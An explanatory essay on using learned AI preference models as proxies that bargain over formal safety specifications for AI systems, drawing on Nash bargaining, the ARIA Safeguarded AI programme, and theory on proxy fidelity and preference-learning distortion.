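# AI models of people's preferences as their representatives in bargaining over AI safety specifications

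## What is proposed, and the ideas it rests on

A safety specification formally states what an AI system must not cause, or how probable that outcome is allowed to be. Some researchers want mathematical proof, before anyone switches on a powerful AI system, that it will meet its specification. Such a proof does not settle what the specification should contain. People affected by the system will want different limits, and they will have to bargain when argument does not resolve their disagreements.

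People would find it hard to bargain over formal specifications themselves. The subject is technical, there may be millions of parties, and a developer could generate candidate policies much faster than a committee could read them. The proposal is therefore to train an AI model on what a person or group wants and have it bargain in their place. The person or group is called the principal, and the model is called the proxy. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have built a system in which proxies bargain over a formal safety specification, so the proposal rests on designs, theory and evidence from other settings.

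### An AI that runs an electricity grid

Suppose a grid operator wants an AI controller to balance supply and demand. The controller would decide which power stations run, when batteries discharge and, in an emergency, which districts lose power. Running the network close to its limits saves money but makes a blackout more likely. Before the controller goes live, someone must specify how much of that risk it may take.

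*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components that together could show that the controller stays within a limit. The world model is a mathematical description of the controller's environment, covering demand, weather, the failure rates of cables, and how each switching decision affects the rest. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable in terms of that model. For example, it might require that the probability of a hospital losing power for over an hour stay below *p* in any year. The verifier checks the controller, which can remain a black box, against the specification within the world model and outputs a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

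A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of an error is one in 10,000 each day, a flawless proof supports about 96 per cent confidence over a year.

None of the components supplies *p*. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's own risk criteria, ideally reached through collective deliberation. *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, gives a more exact criterion, an upper bound on the probability that the controller harms somebody who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing. Dalrymple suggests grid balancing as a possible early demonstration. People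 would still have to set the bound and decide what counts as harm and whose harm counts.

A single number may also be too crude. Specialists in nuclear and aviation safety use societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals, ARIA asked for ways to elicit such curves for AI. A home-dialysis patient and the operator of an aluminium smelter would draw different curves, and no measurement of the grid can show which is right. A proof that an AI system meets its specification would not show that the specification is fair. Dalrymple saw a substantial risk in his own approach that specifications might leave out the views of some people they affect.

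### What a bargaining solution computes

Bargaining theory describes each possible agreement by its utilities, one number for each party. It also needs a disagreement point, which lists what each party gets if the talks fail. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here uᵢ is party *i*'s utility from the agreement and dᵢ is its utility without one. This rule is the Nash bargaining solution, and Nash proved that it is the only one that meets four conditions. No other agreement can make one party better off without making another worse off (Pareto optimality). Parties in identical positions get identical results. Rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change which agreement is chosen, and neither does removing an option that would not have been chosen.

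In an invented example, hospitals and factories bargain over the grid's blackout limit. The strictest feasible limit is worth 10 to the hospitals and 0 to the factories, the loosest is worth 0 to the hospitals and 10 to the factories, and the two values always add up to 10 in between. If the talks fail, human operators keep running the grid, which is worth 2 to each side. An agreement can therefore add 6 points in total. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split those points equally, so each side gains 3 and ends up with 5.

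A different fallback alone can change the outcome. Suppose the old control room is failing, and the factories own working generators while the hospitals' are worn out, so a breakdown in the talks is worth 0 to the hospitals and 4 to the factories. The joint gain is again 6, but the solution now gives the hospitals 3 and the factories 7. The limit is much looser, although nobody's opinion about blackouts has changed. Under Nash's rule, a party gets less if it would do worse without a deal, which is an odd principle for deciding how many people may die.

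A proxy therefore has to know its principal's wishes and fallback. It also has to know how much worse a ten-hour outage is than a one-hour one, and whether a small chance of the first outweighs the near certainty of the second. The units it uses don't matter, since rescaling makes no difference. Parties of unequal standing can have unequal weights, which enter the formula as exponents on their gains. Data about a principal's preferences can't show what that principal's weight should be.

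### The Open Agency Architecture

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft by Dalrymple (who writes online as davidad), set out an early plan for building such a bargain into an AI system. He wanted a system that could end the period of acute danger from AI without causing a catastrophe itself, so he separated learning about the world and people's wishes from planning, and planning from action.

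An agenda-setting system first helps the parties' representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are negotiable. For a power grid, they might decide that the length of outages is negotiable but cutting power to intensive-care wards is not.

AI services that davidad calls modellers build the world model, and others, called elicitors, help people express what they want in that model's formal language. Some elicitors work adversarially, generating scenarios that satisfy everything people have asked for so far but that those people would hate. For example, a resident who has asked only for few outages on average might see a plan in which all the outages fall on her own district, and she would then add a clause about spreading them across districts.

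These formal wishes go into a version-control system, the software programmers use to track changes to shared code. Preference models need version control because they depend on the world model. For example, once the modellers add home batteries to the simulated grid, an old clause about "loss of power" no longer has a clear meaning, and somebody has to restate it.

Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and reward, then produces candidate policies under various weightings of the parties' wishes, while a verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong. The bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a Pareto-optimal one. It can draw on a public, checkable source of random numbers, presumably because the best compromise between two policies is sometimes a lottery. Pareto optimality by itself narrows the choice very little.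 In the hospitals and factories case, every limit from the strictest to the loosest is Pareto-optimal, since any change helps one side and hurts the other. The solver therefore needs a further rule, and davidad names none, though Nash's is the obvious candidate.

Finally, the stakeholders receive reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether to deploy the policy, perhaps by weighted majority vote.

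The parties in davidad's plan are human representatives and stakeholders. AI services help them set the agenda and express their preferences formally, and the people make the final decision on deployment. But the solver needs a utility for every stakeholder under every policy, and no representative could score thousands of policies by hand. A formal preference model has to supply the utilities instead, which makes it much like a proxy. A person writes this model with help and can have it explained line by line, whereas a proxy trained on data may be a neural network that nobody can read.

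davidad hopes to avoid formalising everything that people value by finding a short list of features, each of which people can understand, such that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that he proofread, gives his analogy that one can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels without deeply understanding music. If he is right, a proxy would mostly have to know what its principal cannot tolerate, which is a smaller task than knowing the principal's whole outlook.

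The need for a formal specification makes things harder, because a proxy learns from people's informal judgements, which are inconsistent. When readers asked why anybody should bother with a formal specification, davidad pointed to this inconsistency, which he said occurs between people, within one person, and across situations that ought to be equivalent. He compared formal specifications with laws, which he thinks have done much to reduce bad outcomes.

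### A political bargain in place of outer alignment

Outer alignment is the task of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people want. Kolly and Segerie object that the plan replaces this task with a political bargain, so the system would pursue whatever the parties had agreed on. They ask who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies, generations, even people who do not exist yet), how anyone would represent them, how much weight each would get, and how to evaluate each one's gains and losses in each scenario. They grant that most parties might put human survival first and that adversarial testing might expose harmful demands, but they are unsure whether the plan as a whole would be robust.

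The objection is weaker for a grid, because bargaining among interested parties is a familiar way to set limits on industrial risk. It is serious for an AI system with influence over the whole world, and better proxies would answer only part of it. A good proxy would help represent a party and evaluate its gains and losses, but it would not settle who gets a proxy or how much that proxy's utilities count. Future generations seem to need a proxy most, but they are also the one party that can never say whether the proxy represents them accurately.

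### Two designs

An AI model can take a principal's place in two ways. In the solver design, the proxy is a learned preference model that only predicts how much its principal would value a given policy for the grid. The bargaining solver computes one outcome from the predictions for all principals, without any exchange of offers. In the agent design, the proxy is a negotiating agent that makes, rejects and accepts offers itself. Such an agent needs a mandate, meaning limits within which it may commit its principal.

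The solver design depends entirely on fidelity, which is how closely the proxy reproduces what its principal would choose or the outcome the principal would have obtained. Dalrymple and colleagues are wary of learning specifications from data. They point out that most kinds of data cannot single out one reward function (a numerical score of how good each outcome is), however much is collected. Two preference models could thus agree with everything a patient has ever said about short outages and disagree completely about a three-day blackout that she has never thought about. Safety specifications are largely about events like that blackout, which people have not considered. Dalrymple and colleagues add that many learning methods are highly sensitive to their assumptions about where the data came from, and that the result is usually impossible to interpret.

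Negotiating agents share this difficulty, and their skill also affects the result. A more skilled agent can win more for a principal with the same preferences, so the outcome depends on who has the better software. A solver removes that advantage by treating all utilities alike, but every party must then trust whoever runs it and sets the weights. A party can still try to gain by reporting exaggerated preferences.

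### Wider proposals

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay from outside the literature on formal verification, makes an ambitious case for negotiating agents. Krier, the head of a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. The essay starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal, without regulation, if bargaining were cheap and easy. It rarely is, because people must find one another, haggle and enforce what they agree. Krier thinks AI agents could bring these costs close to nothing. Each person would have an agent that builds a detailed, "never perfect" model of them through conversation and then negotiates on their behalf with millions of other agents.

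In one of Krier's examples, the agent for a family whose child has asthma quotes a high price for diesel lorries to use the street, and each lorry's agent works out whether to pay or go round. In another, an agent represents a principal who would pay slightly more for clean electricity, but only at off-peak hours. Krier expects some people to hold out for absurd sums. His remedy is a voluntary club whose members privately state the least they would accept. Software then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for the whole group.

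Most of this carries over poorly to a safety specification. A lorry can take another street, and if its agent misjudges the price, the error is small and the agent can correct it on the next trip. A grid has one blackout limit, which binds everybody on the network, and an error in it may not show until there is a blackout. Bargaining by willingness to pay would also let the rich buy looser limits at other people's risk. Krier provides a second mode for community values, in which everyone's vote counts equally regardless of wealth, and that mode is much closer to what a specification would need.

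Unequal agents are a problem in either mode. A reader commenting on the essay's Cosmos Institute page argues that a world of contracts for everything may still favour those with better agents, who will be the rich, and that the gap between agents could be wider than the gap between human minds ever was. Economists have begun to study the commercial side. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the market effects of agents that search, negotiate and transact for people, treats their adoption as a trade-off between the quality of people's decisions and the effort they save.

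In 2023, Jan Leike, who then helped to lead alignment research at OpenAI, proposed importing society's values into AI systems through simulated deliberation. Small groups of citizens would discuss questions of value with help from AI, and a language model would learn from the records to simulate how such a group might deliberate on a new question. The model would represent a whole discussion rather than a single person. A principal who suspects that a simulated panel got its view of blackouts wrong would therefore have no single proxy to inspect. There may also be no bargaining, since the simulated citizens are supposed to persuade one another.

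### What became of the research programme

Dalrymple now says his ARIA thesis has made his 2022 draft largely outdated, though he still regards the newer plan as an open agency architecture. The newer plan also still includes bargaining. One part of the £59 million programme, which he called sociotechnical integration, was to develop processes for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks and make go/no-go decisions on deployment. It was also to suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions".

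ARIA's October 2024 call offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of this work. ARIA wanted tools for collective deliberation about specifications and risk thresholds, and bargaining solutions for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances cannot be reconciled. It said the solutions need not involve AI. ARIA's page on the funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, lists six teams. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberative specifications, and Markus Brill, a voting theorist, works on combining people's safety preferences. The other four projects concern law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of AI laboratories and privacy-preserving verification. No project title mentions proxies that bargain.

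Brill also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026), an ARIA-funded paper about which options a society should consent to. One example is which decisions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Every voter reports a utility for each option and the set of options she finds acceptable. The output is a set of permitted options, which may be empty or include every option, and the choice among them is made later.

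Nash's rule protects a minority through its fallback, while Dong and colleagues give it a veto in proportion to its size. Under one of their rules, a coalition can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. That share is one minus the coalition's share of the voters. Suppose there are ten candidate blackout limits and a hundred voters, of whom 25 depend on medical equipment at home. These 25 can block a limit that none of them accepts if they all prefer at least eight others to it. They can therefore block the two limits they all rank lowest, and a majority cannot override them. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. Rules that lacked one of the protections in theory also violated it in the data.

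In this model, voters state their own preferences. But the model requires a utility for every option, which few people could provide when the options are thousands of control policies. A learned preference model could supply those utilities on their behalf. Dong and colleagues would then have a rule for combining proxies, but it would still be unclear whether the proxies represent the voters well.

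Late in 2025 ARIA moved the money for a planned £18 million machine-learning effort, part of the programme around this research, into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical infrastructure in favour of cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million, according to the main programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the programme changed course because AI had progressed faster than the founders expected and because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely.

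The second reason matters more for the bargaining idea. The original plan needed many powerful parties to agree on specifications, and a bargaining solver would have been useful for that. Proofs about software leave less to bargain over, because the owner of a cryptographic library and its users mostly want the same thing from it. Ammann still lists energy grids as a later application, and she is still interested in eliciting preferences and in quantitative bargaining solutions, now explicitly for cases where information about people's attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

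ARIA is also pursuing negotiating agents in a separate programme. In that programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) envisages AI agents as "our faithful representatives", which continuously align to people's preferences and negotiate on their behalf. He has everyday dealings in mind, such as finding the right services, agreeing terms and enforcing contracts.

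## What theory says about a faithful proxy

A proxy can get its principal the same outcome she would have obtained herself, even if it behaves differently than she would have. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) gives exact definitions of fidelity in outcome, fidelity in behavior, and a standard between the two.

### Three definitions of equivalence

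Jarrett and colleagues model any process in which participants interact under fixed rules until they reach an outcome. At each step, a state records everything that has happened so far, and each participant takes an action, such as making an offer or writing a comment. The rules, called the mechanism, turn the state and the actions into the next state, perhaps with some randomness. After a set number of steps the process ends, and each participant gets a payoff that depends on the final state and on her own preferences.

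Now let proxies replace one or more of the participants. Write π*(a | s) for the probability that the original group takes actions *a* in state *s*, and π̃(a | s) for the same probability once the proxies are in place. Jarrett and colleagues consider three ways in which the two groups could be equivalent:

- Same behaviour: π̃(a | s) = π*(a | s) in every state and for every action. Jarrett and colleagues call such proxies digital clones.
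- Same effect on each transition: take any function that gives a value to each state and the actions in it, and compute the value to expect one step later. Both groups must produce the same answer, whichever function and mechanism one picks from the classes under study.
- Same expected payoffs at the end: the groups may differ along the way, but every participant must expect the same payoff from the process as a whole.

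Suppose a hospital manager would object to a draft blackout limit in two blunt sentences, while her proxy makes the same demands in three polite paragraphs. The proxy is not a clone, and it can also fail the transition test, because that test allows any function, including one that scores bluntness. But if the mediator who revises the draft responds only to the demands, the final limit and the payoffs are the same.

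Jarrett and colleagues prefer the payoff definition for this reason. They think cloning demands too much, because it requires a proxy to copy habits that make no difference to anyone, and also too little, because small deviations can compound over several rounds. The second objection applies only to approximate clones, since an exact clone would get identical results, but approximate clones are the only kind anyone can train. If a proxy concedes slightly too much in its first offer, the other side's reply may put the proxy in a position its principal would never have been in, and the proxy's training data may contain nothing similar.

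They prove that every clone passes the transition test and that every proxy that passes the transition test also passes the payoff test. If the test allows every mechanism and function, only clones pass it. Whenever actions have a feature that never affects payoffs, the payoff definition accepts strictly more proxies than the other two. The proof constructs a proxy that keeps the content of the principal's actions but always uses one fixed style.

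From the payoff definition they derive a measure called representativity:

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here τ is a mechanism, ω is the outcome, Q gives each participant's payoff from that outcome, E is the expected value, and L is some measure of the distance between two lists of payoffs. The name is misleading because the formula measures a discrepancy, so a perfect proxy scores zero and higher scores are worse. The maximum makes the score a worst case over all mechanisms and payoff functions under consideration.

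In the solver design, a proxy's only action is to submit utilities. The Nash solution does not depend on the units of those utilities, so a proxy that doubles all of its principal's utilities scores zero even though it is not a clone. If the solver instead picked the outcome with the highest total utility, the same doubling would give that principal twice the influence. Whether a proxy is faithful therefore depends on the bargaining rule, and anyone who changes the rule has to test the proxies again.

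The measure also compares the payoffs of all participants. A proxy that wins more than its principal would have won counts as unfaithful, even though the principal might be pleased with the result.

Computing the score requires knowing what the principal would have done and how much she would have valued the result. A proxy is useful when she isn't there to show either, so one can only test it on a sample of cases. When Jarrett and colleagues trained proxies for one step of a group discussion, they estimated payoffs with another model, and they concede that human endorsement would be a stronger basis. They also trained the proxies to imitate people's words, which is the cloning objective, and left training for equal payoffs to future work. They intend such proxies for simulations and do not advocate using them in place of accountable humans.

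### How an error enters the bargain

A small example shows why the payoff definition matters for bargaining. Let *x* be the blackout limit, from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest). Party A, the factories, has utility *x*, and Party B, the hospitals, has utility 1 − *x*. This time both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash solution maximises *x*(1 − *x*), so the parties settle on *x* = 0.5 and each gets 0.5.

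Suppose the hospitals' proxy has learned 1 − x² instead of 1 − x. Both formulas fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the limit loosens, so the proxy always ranks the stricter of two limits higher, as the hospitals do. It would answer correctly on any test that asked it to choose between certain outcomes. But the solver now maximises x(1 − x²), whose derivative, 1 − 3x², is zero at x = 1/√3, so the agreed limit is about 0.577. The hospitals' true payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.423, and the factories gain what the hospitals lose. The loss doesn't show in the proxy's estimate of that payoff, which is about 0.667.

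The proxy makes the hospitals seem more averse to risk than they are. The hospitals would be indifferent between a certain limit of 0.5 and a coin toss between the strictest and loosest limits, because both are worth 0.5 to them. The proxy assigns 0.5 to the coin toss but 0.75 to the certain limit, so it would choose the certain limit over any gamble between the two extremes that offered less than a 75 per cent chance of the strictest. Under Nash's rule, a party that seems more averse to risk gets less.

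The loss can be much larger. If the proxy has learned (1 − x)ᵏ for some positive number *k*, it again ranks every certain outcome correctly, and the solution is x = 1/(1 + k). With k = 1/9, the limit moves to 0.9 and the hospitals keep only 0.1. A perfect ranking of certain outcomes therefore doesn't limit how much a principal can lose. The error has the same effect as cutting the hospitals' bargaining weight to a ninth of the factories', since weights also enter Nash's formula as exponents. Checking the official weights wouldn't reveal the error, because they are still equal.

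With k = 2, the error gives the hospitals two thirds at the factories' expense, so each party has reason to care how accurate the other parties' proxies are. If both proxies exaggerate their principals' fear of risk in the same way, so that the factories' proxy has learned 1 − (1 − x)², the errors cancel and the limit returns to 0.5. In this example, errors do harm when they are uneven, as they might be if developers had much better data about some groups than others.

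### An error about the fallback

A proxy that knows its principal's preferences perfectly can still accept a deal she would refuse, because it can be wrong about her disagreement point, which is what she gets if the talks fail. Suppose a deal gives the factories x and the hospitals 1 − x. If the talks fail, cautious human operators will keep running the grid, which is worth 0.6 to the hospitals and 0 to the factories. With an accurate proxy for the hospitals, the solver maximises x(1 − x − 0.6), so x = 0.2 and the hospitals get 0.8. A proxy that has learned a fallback of 0 agrees to x = 0.5, which gives the hospitals 0.5, less than the 0.6 they would have had without a deal.

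In this example, the proxy signs an unacceptable deal whenever it estimates the hospitals' fallback at below 0.2. An estimate between 0.2 and 0.6 produces a deal the hospitals would accept, but a worse one than they could have got. Overestimates are harmful too. Suppose failure to agree is worth 0.3 to the factories and 0.4 to the hospitals, so a deal can make both better off. If the hospitals' proxy estimates their fallback at 0.8, the two sides appear to require 1.1 in total when only 1 is available, and the solver finds no agreement.

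Comparing blackout limits does not reveal the value of a fallback. That value is partly a forecast of who would run the grid and how well, and it changes when somebody buys a generator. One safeguard is ratification, which means a deal binds the hospitals only after they approve it. They could then catch the deal that gives them 0.5 when they could get 0.6 by rejecting it. They would have much more trouble catching the error in the previous example, because 0.423 is still better than the 0 they would get from a breakdown, and nothing in the deal shows that an accurate proxy would have obtained 0.5.

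### What people's choices reveal

Developers usually train preference models on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. The standard way to turn these choices into utilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that a person picks option *a* over option *b* with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b))))

where *u* is utility and β measures how reliably her choices follow it. If β is close to zero, she picks almost at random. If it is very large, she almost always picks the option with the higher utility. Turned round, the formula gives the gap in utility as the logarithm of the odds divided by β. If she picks one option three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1. If she picks another nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and the model infers a gap exactly twice as large, because the logarithm of 9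 is twice that of 3.

The model thus measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses, but Nash bargaining needs utilities that describe her attitude to risk. The textbook way to find those is to compare a certain outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and ask what chance of the best would make the two equally good to her. If she answers 70 per cent, the certain outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same number only if her consistency follows her attitude to risk, and there is no general reason it should.

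A hospital manager might choose a 60-minute outage over a 61-minute one every time because the comparison is easy, and the model would infer that the longer outage is much worse when the two are almost equally bad. She might waver between a guaranteed ten-hour outage and a small chance of a three-day blackout because the comparison is hard, and the model would infer that the two are about equally bad.

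The error in the hospitals' example could arise in this way. People may choose almost at random between two very strict limits, because these look much alike, but they can picture how two loose limits differ. Suppose β is 5 and the manager picks the stricter limit 54 per cent of the time when choosing between 0.1 and 0.2, and 70 per cent when choosing between 0.8 and 0.9. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to her answers would give the curve 1 − x², even if her attitude to gambles between limits followed 1 − x.

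*Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists other reasons why people's choices can differ from their preferences, including habit, tiredness, context and strategy. It mentions evidence that doctors prescribe differently as they tire over the day. In a Bradley-Terry model, a tired person's random mistakes look like mild preferences.

Comparisons can also leave out how much each situation matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves this with two policies that differ on only two prompts, with each policy better on one. For example, two grid controllers might behave identically except that one does better in heatwaves and the other in winter storms. A resident's judgements about each situation would be the same whether heatwaves or storms worried her more, so no method that uses only those judgements can always choose the right controller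 for her. The paper's remedy is to collect data on what people would pay, which recovers utilities over uncertain outcomes but would again favour the rich if used for a safety specification.

Asking people directly about gambles would be a more suitable remedy. Each control policy is already a gamble, with different probabilities of different outages, so a developer could ask people to compare whole policies with the probabilities stated. But safety specifications involve probabilities such as one in 100,000, which few people can intuitively distinguish from one in 10,000.

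If the Bradley-Terry assumption held, and its utilities were also the right ones for gambles, the data Nash bargaining needs would be fairly easy to collect. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal all her utilities up to an additive constant. If the fallback is among the options she compares, that constant cancels in Nash's formula, which subtracts the fallback's utility from the deal's. An unknown β doesn't affect the result either, since it only changes the units.

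Even then, the method works worst for firm convictions. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that deterministic choices don't reveal how intense a preference is. If a resident always rejects any plan that cuts power to intensive-care wards, her answers show that she cares a great deal, but not whether she would accept a one-in-a-million chance of such a cut.

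### Voting on predicted preferences

Theorists have proved more about voting with learned preferences than about bargaining with them. In virtual democracy, software predicts how each person would rank the options in a new case, and a voting rule combines the predictions, so nobody has to vote each time. Kahng, Lee and colleagues studied this method in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) while building a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that decides which organisation receives each food donation. They collected about 100 comparisons from each participating donor, recipient, volunteer and employee, and the resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly.

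Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would probably give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true rankings. They assume that each voter has her own true ranking, that the prediction follows a Mallows model centered on that ranking, and that errors about different voters are independent. In the Mallows model, each pair of options that a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by a number φ below 1.

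Their positive result concerns the Borda count. With ten options, each voter's first choice gets nine points, her second eight, and so on down to zero. If one option's average score on the true rankings beats another's by a large enough margin, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the errors reversed no pairs at the three lowest noise levels. At higher levels, reversals quickly became rarer as the margin between two options grew.

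The negative result applies to voting rules that follow head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking. Many well-known rules do this, including Copeland's and Schulze's. Kahng and colleagues show that, for any noise level and any number of options from three up, there are large electorates with clear majorities for which the predictions will almost certainly produce a different ranking from the voters' actual preferences.

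An invented case based on the proof shows how this happens. Out of 100 voters choosing among ten blackout limits, 55 rank limit P first and limit Q second. The other 45 rank Q first and P last. P wins head to head by 55 to 45. If the proxies swap neighbouring options one time in five, they will put Q above P for about 11 of P's 55 supporters. They will almost never swap a first choice with a last one, so Q keeps nearly all of its own 45 votes and wins by about 56 to 44. Under the Borda count, Q already wins on the true rankings, with an average of 8.45 points to P's 4.95, and errors of this size are far too small to change that.

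These theorems don't cover bargaining, because they take rankings as input and have no utilities, gambles or disagreement point. In the hospitals' case, the proxy got every ranking right and the outcome was still wrong, so a guarantee against ranking errors would not have helped.

The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful for proxies built on language models. If one underlying model serves every principal and systematically underestimates how much people fear long blackouts, all the proxies will err in the same direction, and adding voters will not average the error away. Individual proxies can also be too slow to use when there are many voters. Kahng and colleagues describe an earlier system, with 1.3 million voters, for the split-second dilemmas of self-driving cars. Its designers merged the individual models into one so that it could decide in time, which may have made the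 decisions considerably less accurate.

### How much welfare pooled comparisons lose

Gölz and colleagues ask how well a method can do for people on average using only their comparisons. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 can achieve as little as half the best possible average utility.

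If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options, however many people take part. For β = 5 this is about 2.5.

The proof describes a situation that could easily occur in bargaining over safety. Suppose a fifth of residents depend on medical equipment at home. One control plan protects them, and they value it at 1 and every other plan at 0. The remaining residents value that plan at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority almost always picks the protective plan and the majority picks it about 38 per cent of the time, so overall it wins half of its comparisons. All other pairs of plans also split evenly. The pooled data therefore cannot distinguish the protective plan from the others, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

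Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's comparisons, fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everybody's answers. Its distortion is always above the minimum. For β = 5 the distortion is at most about 6.4, but only if there is no limit on how far training can move the model from the original. In practice the trained model usually has to stay close to the original, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum in both cases. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not the Nash bargaining solution.

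These theorems don't cover bargaining either. They are about average utility, which depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, and Nash bargaining never does that. The lower bound also supports using proxies, because it arises when the data contain one answer per person and nobody can group the answers by what people want. A proxy that learns from many answers by the same principal avoids that problem, though this still requires assuming that how consistently she answers shows how much she cares.

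The theorems of Kahng and of Gölz also support different voting rules. Without the limit on how far the trained model may move, RLHF picks the Borda winner, and Nash learning corresponds to maximal lotteries, a rule that elects the option that beats every other head to head whenever one exists. The Borda count withstands prediction errors but can lose more average utility. Maximal lotteries lose as little as possible but depend on narrow majorities, and in the case of limits P and Q the prediction errors would change their winner. No theorem yet covers prediction errors and lost utility together.

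Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to subgroups. Their method, which also needs just one comparison per person, achieves the same distortion bound for every group specified in advance, even if the groups overlap. The bound approaches 1, the best possible value, for a group whose members share a favourite option. In a test using human ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

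The improvement comes from giving different groups different answers. If half the users want one response and half want another, a policy that treats all users alike satisfies half of them on average, while one that tailors its response to the user's group can satisfy all of them. A chatbot can tailor its answers this way, but the advantage disappears when everyone has to share a single blackout limit.

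### Bargaining with learned utilities

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) come closest to a theorem about proxies in a bargain. They learn a separate Bradley-Terry utility function for each party from that party's own comparisons, then choose one policy for everybody. One of the rules they analyse maximises the product of the parties' utilities, as Nash's formula does.

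In their example, half the population values options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The three options tie in pooled comparisons. Maximising the product of the two halves' separate utilities selects B, which gives each half 0.5. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one when data are finite, and allow for uncertainty by maximising a cautious estimate of the product. If the solver design needs a statistical guarantee, it would probably resemble this bound.

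The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The parties must be known and stable, their answers must be sincere, and the data must cover the relevant options well enough. Each party's utility must be a linear function of the options' features, and these functions must share a simple structure. Zhong and colleagues also take the list of parties and their weights as given.

For maximizing the product of utilities to give the Nash bargaining solution, zero on each party's scale must also mean "no deal". In the example, zero is each party's worst option. If a breakdown in the talks were worth 0.6 to one half of the population, that half would refuse B. Comparisons among A, B and C could not reveal the value of a breakdown, because it is not one of those options.

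The theorem also assumes that Bradley-Terry utilities are the right ones for gambles. Suppose the solver can choose a loose safety specification A, a moderate one B, a strict one C, or a lottery over them. A coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to each side. The solver picks B if both sides value it at 0.6, but if both value it at 0.4, the solver tosses the coin, and the system has a 50% chance of running under the loose specification. Each side ranks the three specifications the same way in both cases, so the outcome depends on B's exact utility, which the Bradley-Terry model estimates from how consistently people chose.

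## What theory says about choosing a proxy to bargain for you

An accidental error in a proxy can help its principal, as it did when the hospitals got two thirds instead of half. A principal who understood this could ask for a proxy that misrepresents her preferences in a way that gets her a better deal. Economists studied this temptation long before AI, because anyone who hires a lawyer, a diplomat or an estate agent can choose one more stubborn than themselves.

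### Delegation as commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) gave the classic account of how an agent can gain from being unable to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Many prices would suit them both, so the result depends on who expects the other to give way. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

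Sending an agent with fixed instructions works only if the seller can see the instructions and nobody can easily change them. If the seller can telephone the agent's directors, it can bargain with them instead. Likewise, a principal would have to be unable to retrain an AI proxy during the talks, because otherwise the principal could still give in. Schelling adds that it may be rational to choose an irrational agent. Such people used to be hard to find and harder to control, but a developer could train a proxy to be as stubborn as its principal wants.

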